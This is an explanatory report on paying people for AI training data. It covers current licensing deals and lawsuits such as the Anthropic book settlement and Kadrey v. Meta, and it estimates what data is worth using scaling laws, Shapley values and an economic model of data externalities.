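# How paying people for training data would change incentives in AI development

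## Who makes AI training data, and who is paid for it now?

AI models learn from training data, which includes text, images, recordings, computer code, and answers or ratings that people write specifically for training. Labs, the companies that train models, get this data from very large numbers of people, most of whom never dealt with a lab. They wrote a forum post, a news story or a novel for other readers, and a lab later copied it or bought it from an aggregator, meaning a platform, publisher or broker that holds many people's work and sells access to it. Since about 2023, labs have begun to pay for some of this material, mostly by paying aggregators. Campaigners and economists have proposed several ways to pay the contributors themselves. Individuals could sell their own data or bargain over it in groups. Governments could charge AI companies a levy, or pay the public a dividend out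 of those companies' revenue. The effect of any of these proposals would depend on what labs use now and what they already pay for.

### What labs train on

Language models learn in stages that use different kinds of data. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text by training on trillions of tokens (the units in which it reads text, each about three quarters of an English word). Programs copied most of this text from the open web, and developers often get it from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Quantity matters more than polish at this stage. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) places the "data wall", where public internet text starts to run out, at around 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words.

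Nobody pays the people who wrote those pages, and it would often be hard to find them. Copying tends to strip away the record of who made a piece of text and the terms for using it. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70% of which left out licence information. Where the datasets did state a licence, it was wrong more than half the time.

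After pre-training, a model can continue a passage but is poor at following instructions. Post-training fixes that with far smaller and more carefully chosen datasets of example answers written by experts, judgments about which of two replies is better, and tasks with a grading scheme. Labs commission much of this material, so its contributors are paid, usually by the hour through firms such as Mercor, which had annualized revenue of about $450 million in 2025.

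Once a model is in use, its users also produce data, because their questions, corrections and complaints can be used in the next round of training. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this an implicit exchange, in which people get a free or subsidised service and the terms of service give the company rights over what they type. The service is a kind of payment, but users never see a price.

Besides scraping the web and commissioning work, labs license the back catalogues of newspapers, academic publishers, stock-photo libraries and music companies. They can use these archives in pre-training, to get cleaner text or images than the web offers, and can also let a finished model search them while answering a question. Labs also train on synthetic data, which another model has generated. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe this as using computing power in place of data, and doubt that it can fully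 replace real material for unusual cases and new subjects.

### Where the money goes

Most public information about training data prices comes from press releases, company filings and news reports. Jia and colleagues used such sources to compile a list of 73 data deals dating from 2016 to 2025. News organisations supplied the data in 26 of them, image libraries in 16, academic publishers and institutions in 15, and platforms built on users' posts in 14. OpenAI was the buyer in 24. The sums published for 15 of the deals total $677.3 million, and for one other deal only a price per book is public.

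That total is a rough minimum. It includes all five years of OpenAI's contract with News Corp, owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, which at $250 million is more than a third of the total. It includes only one year of Google's contract with Reddit, at $60 million. Jia and colleagues used the low end of any price range the press reported, and the 57 deals with no published price add nothing to the total. They warn that their list overrepresents large, English-language and American agreements. Four of the 73 entries, including the one for the *New York Times* and OpenAI, are in litigation, so some of them are arguably not deals.

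It is clearer how much money reached contributors than how much was paid in total. Jia and colleagues found six deals with any revenue sharing. Two of them, run by the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata, share money with news publishers, which decide whether reporters get any of it. The other four cover photographers who supply Adobe's stock library, voice actors at ElevenLabs, musicians at Mubert, and authors at the book publisher HarperCollins.

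Reddit is the clearest example of the usual arrangement, in which the platform is paid and the users who wrote the posts are not. By early 2024 it had signed data licences worth $203 million over their full terms. Reddit did not need to ask its users, because platforms like it require them to accept terms that grant broad rights to reuse their posts. Many companies have rewritten those terms since AI training became a source of income, and the US Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that doing so quietly could count as deceptive.

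Oderinwale and Kazlauskas went through a shorter list of 24 major deals and found that 7 pay the original creator. They describe the other 17 as rewarding only intermediaries, which is stronger than their own list supports. It marks nine deals as paying creators nothing. The other eight include three with unclear terms, a free public dataset, Salesforce's takeover of a software firm, and a court settlement that does pay authors. Nine clear refusals against seven clear payments is a less lopsided picture than 17 against 7, although by value the refusals include the biggest content licences. The terms they report for some of the best-documented deals are these:

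| Seller | Buyer | Reported terms | What the creators receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | more than $250 million over five years, in cash and credits | nothing |
| Reddit | Google | about $60 million a year | nothing |
| Wiley (academic publisher) | Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Perplexity | $23 million | nothing |
| Shutterstock (stock images) | Meta, OpenAI, Google, Apple | $25–30 million a deal | part, through a royalty fund |
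| *Le Monde* | OpenAI, Perplexity | undisclosed | 25% of the revenue, to journalists |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a title | half, to the author |
| Independent video makers | OpenAI, Meta | about $5 million in all, at $1–4 a minute | direct payment |

Among the exceptions, HarperCollins and the video makers have countable units (a title, a minute of footage) with known owners, so it is clear whom to pay. A Reddit thread has hundreds of authors under pseudonyms, and none of them holds a contract that mentions AI. *Le Monde*'s journalists are staff, and they got their quarter of the revenue because a union had the leverage to ask for it. Jia and colleagues code *Le Monde*'s contract with OpenAI as having no revenue share, perhaps because the paper agreed the split with its staff and not with OpenAI.

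Most of the big news licences pay a flat fee for a fixed number of years. As far as the public terms show, the payments don't rise when a lab retrains on the material or earns more from it. News Corp's licence includes credits for OpenAI's services, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that a publisher that uses those credits to build its systems will find it costly to leave OpenAI.

### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

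The largest single payment to contributors came from a lawsuit. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the AI lab Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites, according to the Associated Press (*Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, ABC News, 2026). The piracy claim was still heading for trial when Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, more than twice the total of all the disclosed deals in the list of 73.

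Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The fund covers 482,460 books, or about $3,100 a title, and rights holders had claimed 91.3% of them by April 2026. Authors share the payment for each title with their publishers. Legal fees come out first, though the judge cut them to about 6.8% of the fund from the 12.5% the lawyers had requested. Several appeals followed the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

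Under the settlement terms, Anthropic paid $3,100 per book for downloading books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and for copying them. That is not a going rate for training on a book, although some news reports describe the money as compensation for training. According to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic says that neither collection was in the training data of any model it has sold. If this is right, the payment covers books that its commercial models did not learn from, unless they were trained on other copies.

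The court measured the amount against statutory damages, not the books' usefulness to a model. Statutory damages are the fixed sums that US copyright law allows for infringement, and they start at $750 a work in ordinary cases. The settlement pays about four times that, and the same for every title, whether it was a bestseller or a little-read manual. Owners got nothing for books they had not registered in time with the US Copyright Office. By comparison, Microsoft's licence with HarperCollins, a voluntary deal for actual training rights, paid $5,000 a title.

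Anthropic did not buy any right to future use of the books in the settlement, and it must destroy the pirated files. Rights holders gave up claims over copying up to 25 August 2025, but kept their claims over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic does later. The claims they gave up include those over copying for training, so Anthropic did buy some protection from lawsuits over its past training on the listed books.

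For a lab deciding what to do next, Alsup's ruling matters more than the size of the settlement. If training is lawful and piracy is not, a lab that wants a book has to buy a copy but owes the author no royalty beyond that. Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, maintained in NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) that training on books is fair use. Bartz told NPR that the argument makes little sense when the models produce writing that competes with the authors' own.

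### Whether training needs permission

US copyright law has no rule written for AI training. Labs rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of a protected work without the owner's consent, and judges apply it case by case. Alsup's ruling favored the labs on training. A 2025 ruling also favored Meta over authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, but on the narrower ground that they had not shown that Meta's use of their books affected the market for those books. Other authors could still bring better evidence. The Meta case was still going in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026).

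The first ruling from a US appeals court went against the AI developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes are protected by copyright and that Ross had not made fair use of them.

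How far the ruling reaches is disputed. The judges stressed that theirs was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, and Ross was a direct rival of the company whose text it used. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the rights holders' argument that the reasoning will carry over to generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court went wrong at an earlier step, on whether the headnotes deserved protection at all. The next big test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI, which CCIA, the technology industry's trade body, presents in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) as the most important chance yet to settle the matter. As of November 2026, no court had settled it, according to Williams (2026)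 in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

Elsewhere, the rules depend more on legislation. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out, so a European publisher can opt out and then negotiate. Japan changed its copyright law in 2018 to permit copying for data analysis in most cases, with no opt-out. Courts have only started to apply older copyright rules to AI models. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. Getty Images, which brought the London case, had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

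While the law is unsettled, part of the price a lab pays for a licence is for protection from lawsuits. If the US courts end up agreeing with Alsup, that part of the price will disappear, and labs will pay only for what they cannot easily get by other means, such as a live feed, an archive behind a login, or a clean file in a usable format.

### From training to answers

The market has begun to move that way. When someone asks a chatbot about yesterday's election or a local plumber, the system often searches the web or a private index and writes its answer from the pages it finds. It doesn't retain what it reads, and it needs new pages every day. Publishers have more bargaining power here because the material is new and they can block the programs that collect it.

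The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) summarizes 99 content deals logged by Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who hosts a show about media and AI. In 2024, the vast majority of newly announced deals included training. By Kelly's count, training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50%, and use in answers is catching up. In some newer deals, companies seek sales instead of fees. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI, for instance, adds a button to the chatbot's answers that lets users request a quote from a local business. Kelly does not believe that labs have run out of things to train on, because people record more of the world every year.

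The big flat-fee licences are becoming scarce. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, reports a publishing executive's remark that talks with AI companies have all but stopped. Payments based on use are replacing these licences. The early version charged a fee each time a program fetched a page. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, promoted that model in 2025, but in July 2026 it switched to paying a publisher only when the publisher's content contributes to an answer. Google and Microsoft are testing similar schemes.

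Payment per answer is easier to justify than a lump sum because both sides can see the use being paid for, but it leaves a lot out. Pachal cites research by the firm AirOps, covering more than 548,000 pages, which found that only about 15% of what ChatGPT retrieved ended up in its final answers. Some of the remaining 85% still shapes what the chatbot writes. A separate study of 1.4 million prompts found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit to understand a topic but rarely credits it. Payment per answer also misses text that a model absorbed in pre-training, since the system retrieves nothing when it uses that text.

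The money still goes to whoever runs the website, so freelance writers and forum users depend on the aggregator to pass it on, just as they do with a training licence. Sometimes the money doesn't reach even the website. Brokers such as Exa crawl the web and sell access to what they find for around $1 per 1,000 pages, and the magazine publisher People Inc. complains that they take its content for free. ProRata, one of the six revenue-sharing entries in Jia and colleagues' list, signed up more than 500 news publishers by promising them a share but, as far as Kelly knows, has not yet paid them.

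## How much is one person's data worth to a model?

No payment so far has been based on a measurement of how much the data contributed to a model. Statutory damages set the scale of the Anthropic settlement, and the news licences came out of private negotiations. People who argue about what contributors deserve use very different standards, often without saying which.

There are four common measures of what data is worth. Marginal value is how much worse a model would be without a piece of data if all the other data stayed in place. Replacement cost is what a lab would have to pay people to produce the same amount of data again. Market price is what a buyer has paid. The fourth measure is a share of the model's total value, calculated by setting aside some of the money the model earns for data and dividing it among the contributors. For an ordinary book, these measures range from about ten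 cents to $5,000.

### What it would cost to write the text again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated the replacement cost of the text used to train 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They calculated what it would cost to pay people to type the same number of words of coherent prose. They based the estimate on volume rather than quality because most labs disclose little about their training text beyond how much they used.

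One paper's estimate of what writers would be paid assumes that they produce 30 words a minute. That is slow for typing but very fast for writing, because it leaves no time for thought, research or editing. The paper notes that it would have taken two hours to write at that speed, and it took much longer. The estimate also assumes pay of $3.85 an hour, the median legal minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, 1,000 words cost about $2.14. A 70,000-word novel costs $150, and a 300,000-word textbook costs $642 and takes a week of nonstop typing.

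Kandpal and Raffel then compared each total with the cost of training the model, counting chips, electricity and, for some models, researchers' salaries. For all 64 models, the text would have cost more than the training. They put the difference at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of the training run. The figure was about 300 times for GPT-4 and 6,000 times for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, well above their stated range. Many of the recent datasets would have cost more than $10 billion.

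Both assumptions are meant to keep the estimate low. By the same method, the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would be worth $85,560. Its publisher spent nearly 400 times as much, $32 million, on the 15th edition, not counting printing.

Even at very low wages, commissioning their pre-training data would have cost labs far more than they spend on computing. They depend instead on writing that people have already done, either in their free time or for wages from someone else. This arithmetic does not settle whether labs owe contributors what commissioning the data would have cost.

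One difficulty is that text is nonrival, meaning any number of labs can use it at once. Kandpal and Raffel charge each model the full cost of its dataset, so a blog post that appears in fifty of the datasets counts fifty times, though its author wrote it once. If the labs split the cost of one shared collection, the gap between data costs and training costs would be much smaller. The ratio also depends on the training bill, so a lab that finds a cheaper way to train looks worse on this measure even if it uses the same data.

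Labs also would not buy everything at these prices. Replacement cost works better as a ceiling on what a lab would pay for ordinary prose, because a lab facing a higher price could hire typists instead. It does not limit the price of text that typists cannot produce, such as a newspaper's reporting from 1975.

The calculation also needs the moral premise that a company should pay for labour when it profits from the product. Kandpal and Raffel raise the main objection themselves. A software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, speeds up the company's product and gets a raise, and nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger anything. Readers convinced by that comparison can accept every number in the paper and still conclude that labs owe nothing. Rejecting it, perhaps because no engineer reads the whole web and then competes with its writers, still leaves open why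 the debt should equal the cost of retyping.

### What a model loses without one book

The direct way to measure a book's marginal value is to train the same model twice, once with the book and once without it, and compare the results. For a large model, that would cost millions of dollars per book, and the random variation between two training runs would be much larger than the book's effect.

Scaling laws give a rough answer. These are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs, so that they can predict a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI lab DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted the best-known one, the Chinchilla law, which takes its name from a model they built:

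loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The last term is the loss caused by limited data, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated as 410.7/D^0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, about 20 per parameter. At that size, the data term is 0.163 out of a total loss of about 1.94. Removing one book of 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) would cut the text by one fourteen-millionth and raise the loss by 0.28 × 0.163 ÷ 14,000,000, or about 3 billionths.

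That change would be too small to detect. The lab could also avoid it by replacing the book with any other 100,000 tokens, because every token counts the same in this formula. At the broker Exa's price of about $1 per 1,000 pages, and with 1,000 tokens to a page, the replacement web text would cost ten cents.

Removing many books at once does far more damage per book:

| Text removed | Rise in loss | Rise per book removed |
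|---|---|---|
| One book | 0.000000003 | 3.3 billionths |
| 90% of the text (12.6 million books) | 0.148 | 11.7 billionths |
| 99% of the text (13.9 million books) | 0.429 | 31 billionths |

Removing 90% of a model's training text hurts its performance about 3.6 times as much per book as removing a single book. Removing 99% hurts it about 9.5 times as much per book. This is because each additional book helps a model less as its training set grows.

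This is why the whole is worth more than the sum of the marginal values. The marginal values of all 14 million books add up to 0.046, but the loss from removing nine-tenths of the books is 0.148, more than three times as much. Each marginal value is calculated as if everyone else's text were still there, which would not be true if many people withdrew together. A lab that paid each contributor the marginal value of their own text would pay far less in total than all the text is worth to it.

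The exact figures are not very reliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got a different data term, 2085.43/D^0.3658. They traced the difference to two mistakes. The original paper had rounded the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, and the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. With the corrected term, removing one book raises the model's loss by about 2 billionths, and removing 90% of the text raises it by 4.0 times as much per book.

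Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to runs on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, so 1.4 trillion is beyond the range of either version. Newer formulas also fit better. The one in *Skaling* (2026) had about half the error of the Chinchilla formula on one large set of training runs, within the range of the data. It lets the effect of data depend on model size, whereas the Chinchilla formula assumes that removing a book harms a small model and a large one equally. The example is useful for little more than estimating orders of magnitude and the effect of removing data in bulk.

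It also treats all text as alike and averages over everything a model might have to predict, which hides the effect of one book on a model's answers to questions about that book. *Cloze Encounters*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, tests how well models from four labs fill in a missing word in passages from books inside and outside Books3, a collection of pirated books. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, accepts that access to Books3 measurably affected how well models recalled particular books, but objects that this is no evidence about summarising, reasoning or following instructions, which are what make the models useful.

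The two findings are compatible because a single book can add almost nothing to a model's general ability and still greatly improve its answers about that book. An author whose readers might ask a chatbot for the plot will care mostly about those answers.

### The single book in court

Meta has already used the low marginal value of a single book as a legal defence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit that authors brought over the use of their books to train its Llama models. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) described what any one book adds as "infinitesimally small and negligible". It relied on declarations from two expert witnesses, Ungar on how models learn and Sinkinson on markets.

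Meta concluded from this that no market for licensing books as training data could form. Authors usually keep the right to license their books for training, so a lab would need hundreds of thousands of separate negotiations, perhaps millions. If each book is worth next to nothing as data, negotiating for it would cost more than it is worth. Meta argued that this applies even more strongly to blog posts, press releases and emails.

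The figure that got the most attention came from one of Meta's experts, who said that a single book changed a model's score on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which was "no different from noise". In April 2025, the computer scientist Nick Vincent discussed the number and passed on a caution from the machine-learning researcher Lucas Beyer that such results depend on model size, training length, choice of test and variation between runs. The number is best read as the smallest change the test could detect. If each book added 0.06%, fewer than 2,000 books would add up to a perfect score, so the true effect of a typical book must be far smaller.

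Vincent mainly objects to measuring the value of one book at all. Removing a single item tells you its value only if each author acts alone. If everyone who ever wrote anything acted together, all of a model's performance would depend on them. He thinks both cases are unrealistic and would rather see estimates for whole industries, firms and interest groups. He also thinks no technical method can pick the right group size, because that depends on how well the people who made the data can organise.

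Meta's internal tests measured the effect of adding groups of books to the training data. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, citing the court documents, reported that adding science, technology and fiction books raised Llama's score by 4.5% on BoolQ, a test of 15,942 yes-or-no questions, and that adding fiction alone raised it by 6%. On another test, SIQA, the gain was 5.5%. The site calculated that 5% on BoolQ is almost 800 more correct answers. Fiction alone oddly did better than the wider mix, which suggests that the scores are also quite noisy. Still, gains of this size are easy to see, unlike the contribution of a single book.

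According to the authors' lawyers in the *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta planned to train on LibGen, a pirate library, to see how performance changed with the amount of data, and then use the results to decide which licences to buy. Its staff later compared publishers' catalogues with the pirated files and dropped one deal after finding that LibGen already held 90% of that publisher's catalogue.

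That is a marginal value calculation, so the answer depends heavily on what the buyer already has. Meta already had the rest of the catalogue for free, so the catalogue was worth only the missing tenth to it. A lab with free copies will find almost any licence poor value. Meta also had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to the data's usefulness. An employee wrote that if Meta licensed even one book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy".

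The same filing shows that Meta estimated OpenAI was spending well over $230 million a year on licences, and that in June 2024 Meta planned to license 10–20% of the text for Llama 4. Meta replied that it wanted licences only for small amounts of data it could not get otherwise, and that no reasonable budget would buy the tens of trillions of good tokens an advanced model needs. Both sides' evidence is consistent with a buyer paying large sums for a big collection it lacks and almost nothing for any one item in it.

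In his 2025 ruling for Meta, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described books as "especially valuable" training data. They are long, consistent and well written, and they help a model handle long stretches of text at once. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

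None of this helped the authors, because Chhabria held that they had no right to a market in training licences. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, explains that this applied even if such a market existed, so the ruling did not depend on what a book is worth. Chhabria thought the authors would have done better to argue that AI-written books would flood the market and cut their sales. That argument concerns harm to the author, which none of the four yardsticks measures. A lesser-known biography might add nothing detectable to a model and still lose most of its readers to books the model writes.

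### Dividing the credit

Game theory has a standard way to divide a joint gain that avoids the shortfall in marginal values. It is the Shapley value, and in 2019 Ghorbani and Zou applied it to training data. Imagine contributors arriving one at a time while a lab retrains its model after each arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average improvement at the moment they arrive, over every possible order of arrival. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) gives the equivalent formula:

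value of i = (1/n) × sum, over every group S without i, of [v(S with i) − v(S)] ÷ C(n−1, |S|)

Here n is the number of contributors, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on group S's data. |S| is the size of the group, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of groups of that size that leave out contributor i.

Suppose Ana and Ben have each written up the same facts about bridges, and Carla has written about birds. A model trained on Ana's text, Ben's text or both scores 6 on some test. Adding Carla's text always raises the score by 4, so a model trained on all three texts scores 10. The marginal value of a person's text is how much the score would drop without it. By that measure, Carla's text is worth 4, but Ana's and Ben's are each worth nothing because the other's contains the same facts, so no one is credited with the remaining 6 points. Shapley's rule instead averages what each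 person's text adds over every order in which the three could be added. Ana's text adds 6 in the half of the orders where it comes before Ben's and nothing in the other half, so she gets 3. Ben also gets 3 and Carla gets 4, for a total of 10.

The same rule gives each book in the Chinchilla example a much higher value. A model that guesses evenly among 32,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 10.4, and training on 1.4 trillion tokens lowers it by about 8.4. If all 14 million books are alike, they share that improvement equally, and each is credited with about 600 billionths, or some 185 times its marginal value.

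An exact calculation needs a separate training run for every possible group of contributors. Three contributors form eight groups, and thirty form over a billion. Ghorbani and Zou instead add contributors in a random sample of the possible orders. Partway through each order, new contributors stop making a noticeable difference, and the method counts all later contributions in that order as zero. It still takes too many training runs to use on a commercial language model.

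Wang and colleagues avoided the retraining in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024). A model learns through many small updates, each based on a small batch of text. At each update, they use Shapley's rule to divide the improvement in the model's loss on a fixed test set among the examples in the batch. An example's score is its total over the whole run, and all the scores add up to the model's overall improvement.

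*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the lab is limited to test material chosen before training starts. This matters for a payment scheme because the choice determines whose data looks useful. If the test is full of Python problems, programmers' posts will score higher than poems. The scores also describe only one training run. They do not predict how the model would have turned out if a contributor had withdrawn, which a lab would need to know before letting that contributor go.

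Influence functions, an older statistical tool, aim to predict how a model would differ if the lab had left out a training example. For generative models, Kandpal and Raffel explain, they usually predict how much less likely a given answer would become. The calculation compares the direction in which the example pushed the model's parameters with the direction that would make the answer more likely. It corrects for how sensitive the model is to each kind of change. If the directions line up, the example gets credit for the answer.

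Researchers have reduced the computation needed by compressing these directions before comparing them. Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched over 160 billion tokens for the examples that most influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. That is about a ninth of the text used to train Chinchilla in 2022. They also found that the most influential passages often did not state the relevant fact, and that an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. Payment by influence would therefore sometimes go to people whom readers would not think to credit.

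Researchers can check such an estimate by removing some data, retraining the model, and seeing whether it changes as predicted. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report that for large neural networks the existing estimates often correlate only weakly with the actual change. Their own method comes close to the true result, but it requires working backwards through the whole training run for each output, and they tested it on models far smaller than a commercial chatbot. Estimates for groups of training examples may be more usable. Koh and colleagues (2019), working with simple models, found that influence functions tracked which groups mattered more, although the estimated size of the effect was often far off. Kandpal and Raffel consider many of these methods still impractical for large language models. They add that a less computationally demanding method, which looks for training text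 similar to the output, is probably too inaccurate to decide anyone's pay.

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) built a royalty scheme on Shapley's rule. They treat copyright owners as the players, since there are far fewer owners than documents. They score each group of owners by how likely a model trained only on that group's works would have been to produce a given output. From these scores they calculate each owner's Shapley value and pay owners in proportion. They tested the scheme on image generators with a handful of rights holders, whereas a general-purpose language model has millions. People whose income depends on a score will also look for ways to raise it.

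A scheme like this divides a sum of money among the people who supplied data, but it doesn't determine how large that sum should be. The data versions of the Shapley calculation attribute all of the model's improvement to text and none to chips or engineers, so data's share of revenue has to be set by negotiation or law.

The total amount paid to contributors matters more than how precisely it is divided. According to the district court, Meta forecast revenue from generative AI of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years. Suppose contributors received 10% of this, spread evenly over a training set of 15 trillion tokens. A 100,000-token book would then earn roughly $300 to $930 over the decade. At 1%, it would earn roughly $30 to $93, and better attribution would not change that average.

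### What buyers have paid

Market prices come from real transactions, but they are set per title, per page or per year of access, which makes them hard to compare. The table converts some of them to dollars per million tokens, counting a book as 100,000 tokens and a web page as 1,000, and lists them next to two estimates of what text costs to produce. It omits the large news and forum licences because the reported terms for News Corp and Reddit don't include the amount of text.

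| Basis | Amount | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from the broker Exa | about $1 per 1,000 pages | 1 |
| Replacement cost, at Kandpal and Raffel's rate | $3.85 an hour, 30 words a minute | 1,600 |
| Anthropic settlement | about $3,100 a book | 31,000 |
| HarperCollins licence to Microsoft | $5,000 a title | 50,000 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 15th edition, cost to produce | $32 million for 40 million words | 600,000 |

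The rows measure different things. Exa's fee is for delivery, and the Anthropic figure is closer to a penalty than a price. Only the HarperCollins row shows a lab paying for the right to train.

The two book payments are 20 to 30 times Kandpal and Raffel's rate, but they are less generous than that suggests, because the rate assumes people write without stopping to think. An author who spent 1,000 hours on a HarperCollins title and received half of the $5,000 earned $2.50 an hour from the licence, on top of whatever the book earned from sales.

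Neither payment could be the standard rate for all of a model's training data. At $50,000 per million tokens, 15 trillion tokens would cost $750 billion. Microsoft could pay that much per title because it was buying a small, selected set of books from a seller with clear rights to them, and the rest of the text came from cheaper sources.

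## Why is data so cheap when people sell it one by one?

A single book adds almost nothing to a model that has learned from millions of others, so a lab has little reason to offer much for it. This explains why offers are low, but not why people accept them. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains why people accept low offers for personal data, meaning records of what they do, like and buy. The explanation starts from the fact that data about one person is usually also data about other people.

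Economists call the effect of a deal on someone outside it an externality. One externality of sharing data is that companies learn something about people who resemble the sharer without asking them. Slides by Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) give an extreme case: the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained useful information about some 50 million Facebook users from the 270,000 who had downloaded an app. More often, the company makes a prediction. If it knows which restaurants and television programmes people of a certain age, job and neighbourhood like, it can guess the tastes of a similar person who has shared nothing.

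The neighbour's own data also becomes less valuable, because a company that can already guess most of what it wants to know will pay little for the rest. And the neighbour has less reason to refuse, since withholding the data no longer protects much.

### Two people and a platform

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with two people, here called Dana and Eli, and a platform that wants to predict things about them, such as what they will buy. Predicting one person perfectly is worth 1 to the platform. Dana values her privacy at 0.5, and Eli values his at v. The platform makes each of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer for their data.

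Their tastes have a correlation of ρ, which here runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each person's data reveals their tastes exactly, then Dana's data removes a share ρ² of the platform's uncertainty about Eli, and his does the same for her. Once Dana has sold, Eli has already lost ρ² of his privacy, and selling costs him only what remains. The lowest price he will accept is

price to Eli = v × (1 − ρ²)

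If Dana expects Eli to sell, she will accept 0.5 × (1 − ρ²), and the platform has no reason to pay either of them more than the least they will accept.

If v is 2, Eli's privacy is worth twice as much to him as his data is to the platform, so he should keep his data.

| Correlation | Who sells | Price to Dana | Price to Eli | Net gain to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dana | 0.50 | – | +0.50 |
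| 0.5 | Dana | 0.50 | – | +0.25 |
| 0.9 | both | 0.095 | 0.38 | −0.50 |
| 0.99 | both | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.50 |

When Dana's and Eli's data are uncorrelated, the market works well, since Dana sells and Eli doesn't. At a correlation of 0.5, Eli still refuses, but the platform learns a quarter of what it wants to know about him from Dana's data, and he loses 0.5 without compensation. Above a correlation of about 0.82, the platform does better by buying from both. At 0.9 it pays them 0.475 in total, less than it paid Dana alone when their data were uncorrelated. Dana receives 0.095 and loses 0.5, while Eli receives 0.38 and loses 2. The platform's profit of about 1.5 is less than their combined losses after payment.

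Eli is being sensible when he takes the 0.38, because most of his privacy is gone whatever he does. The waste comes from Dana's sale. Eli loses more from it than she earns, and neither she nor the platform has to take his loss into account.

If v were 0.8, prices would collapse in the same way, but there would be no waste, because each person's data would be worth more to the platform than to its owner. The low prices would only affect how the money was divided. Low prices therefore don't prove that people share too much data. That also requires some people to value their privacy highly and to resemble others, whether those others are willing or reluctant to sell.

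The low prices also depend on expectations. Dana accepts 0.095 only if she thinks Eli will sell. If each expected the other to refuse, neither would sell at these prices, and that outcome would be just as stable. The model assumes that the platform gets whichever stable outcome it prefers. This is a strong assumption about two friends who could phone each other and agree to refuse, and contributors who bargain together could do the same. It is a much weaker assumption about web text because labs have already copied it, so no writer has to guess whether the others will hold out.

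In the paper's full model, each person's data is a noisy signal, so a second noisy reading of the same thing is still worth something. Prices therefore fall less far, from v/2 each for two unrelated people to v/6 each for two identical ones. They fall much further as more people are added, to v ÷ (n × (n + 1)) each for n identical people under the paper's price formula. A thousand people would get about a millionth of v each, or a thousandth of v between them, while each lost nearly all of v. The platform would profit from buying everyone's data as long as v was below n², which is 4 for two identical people and a million for a thousand.

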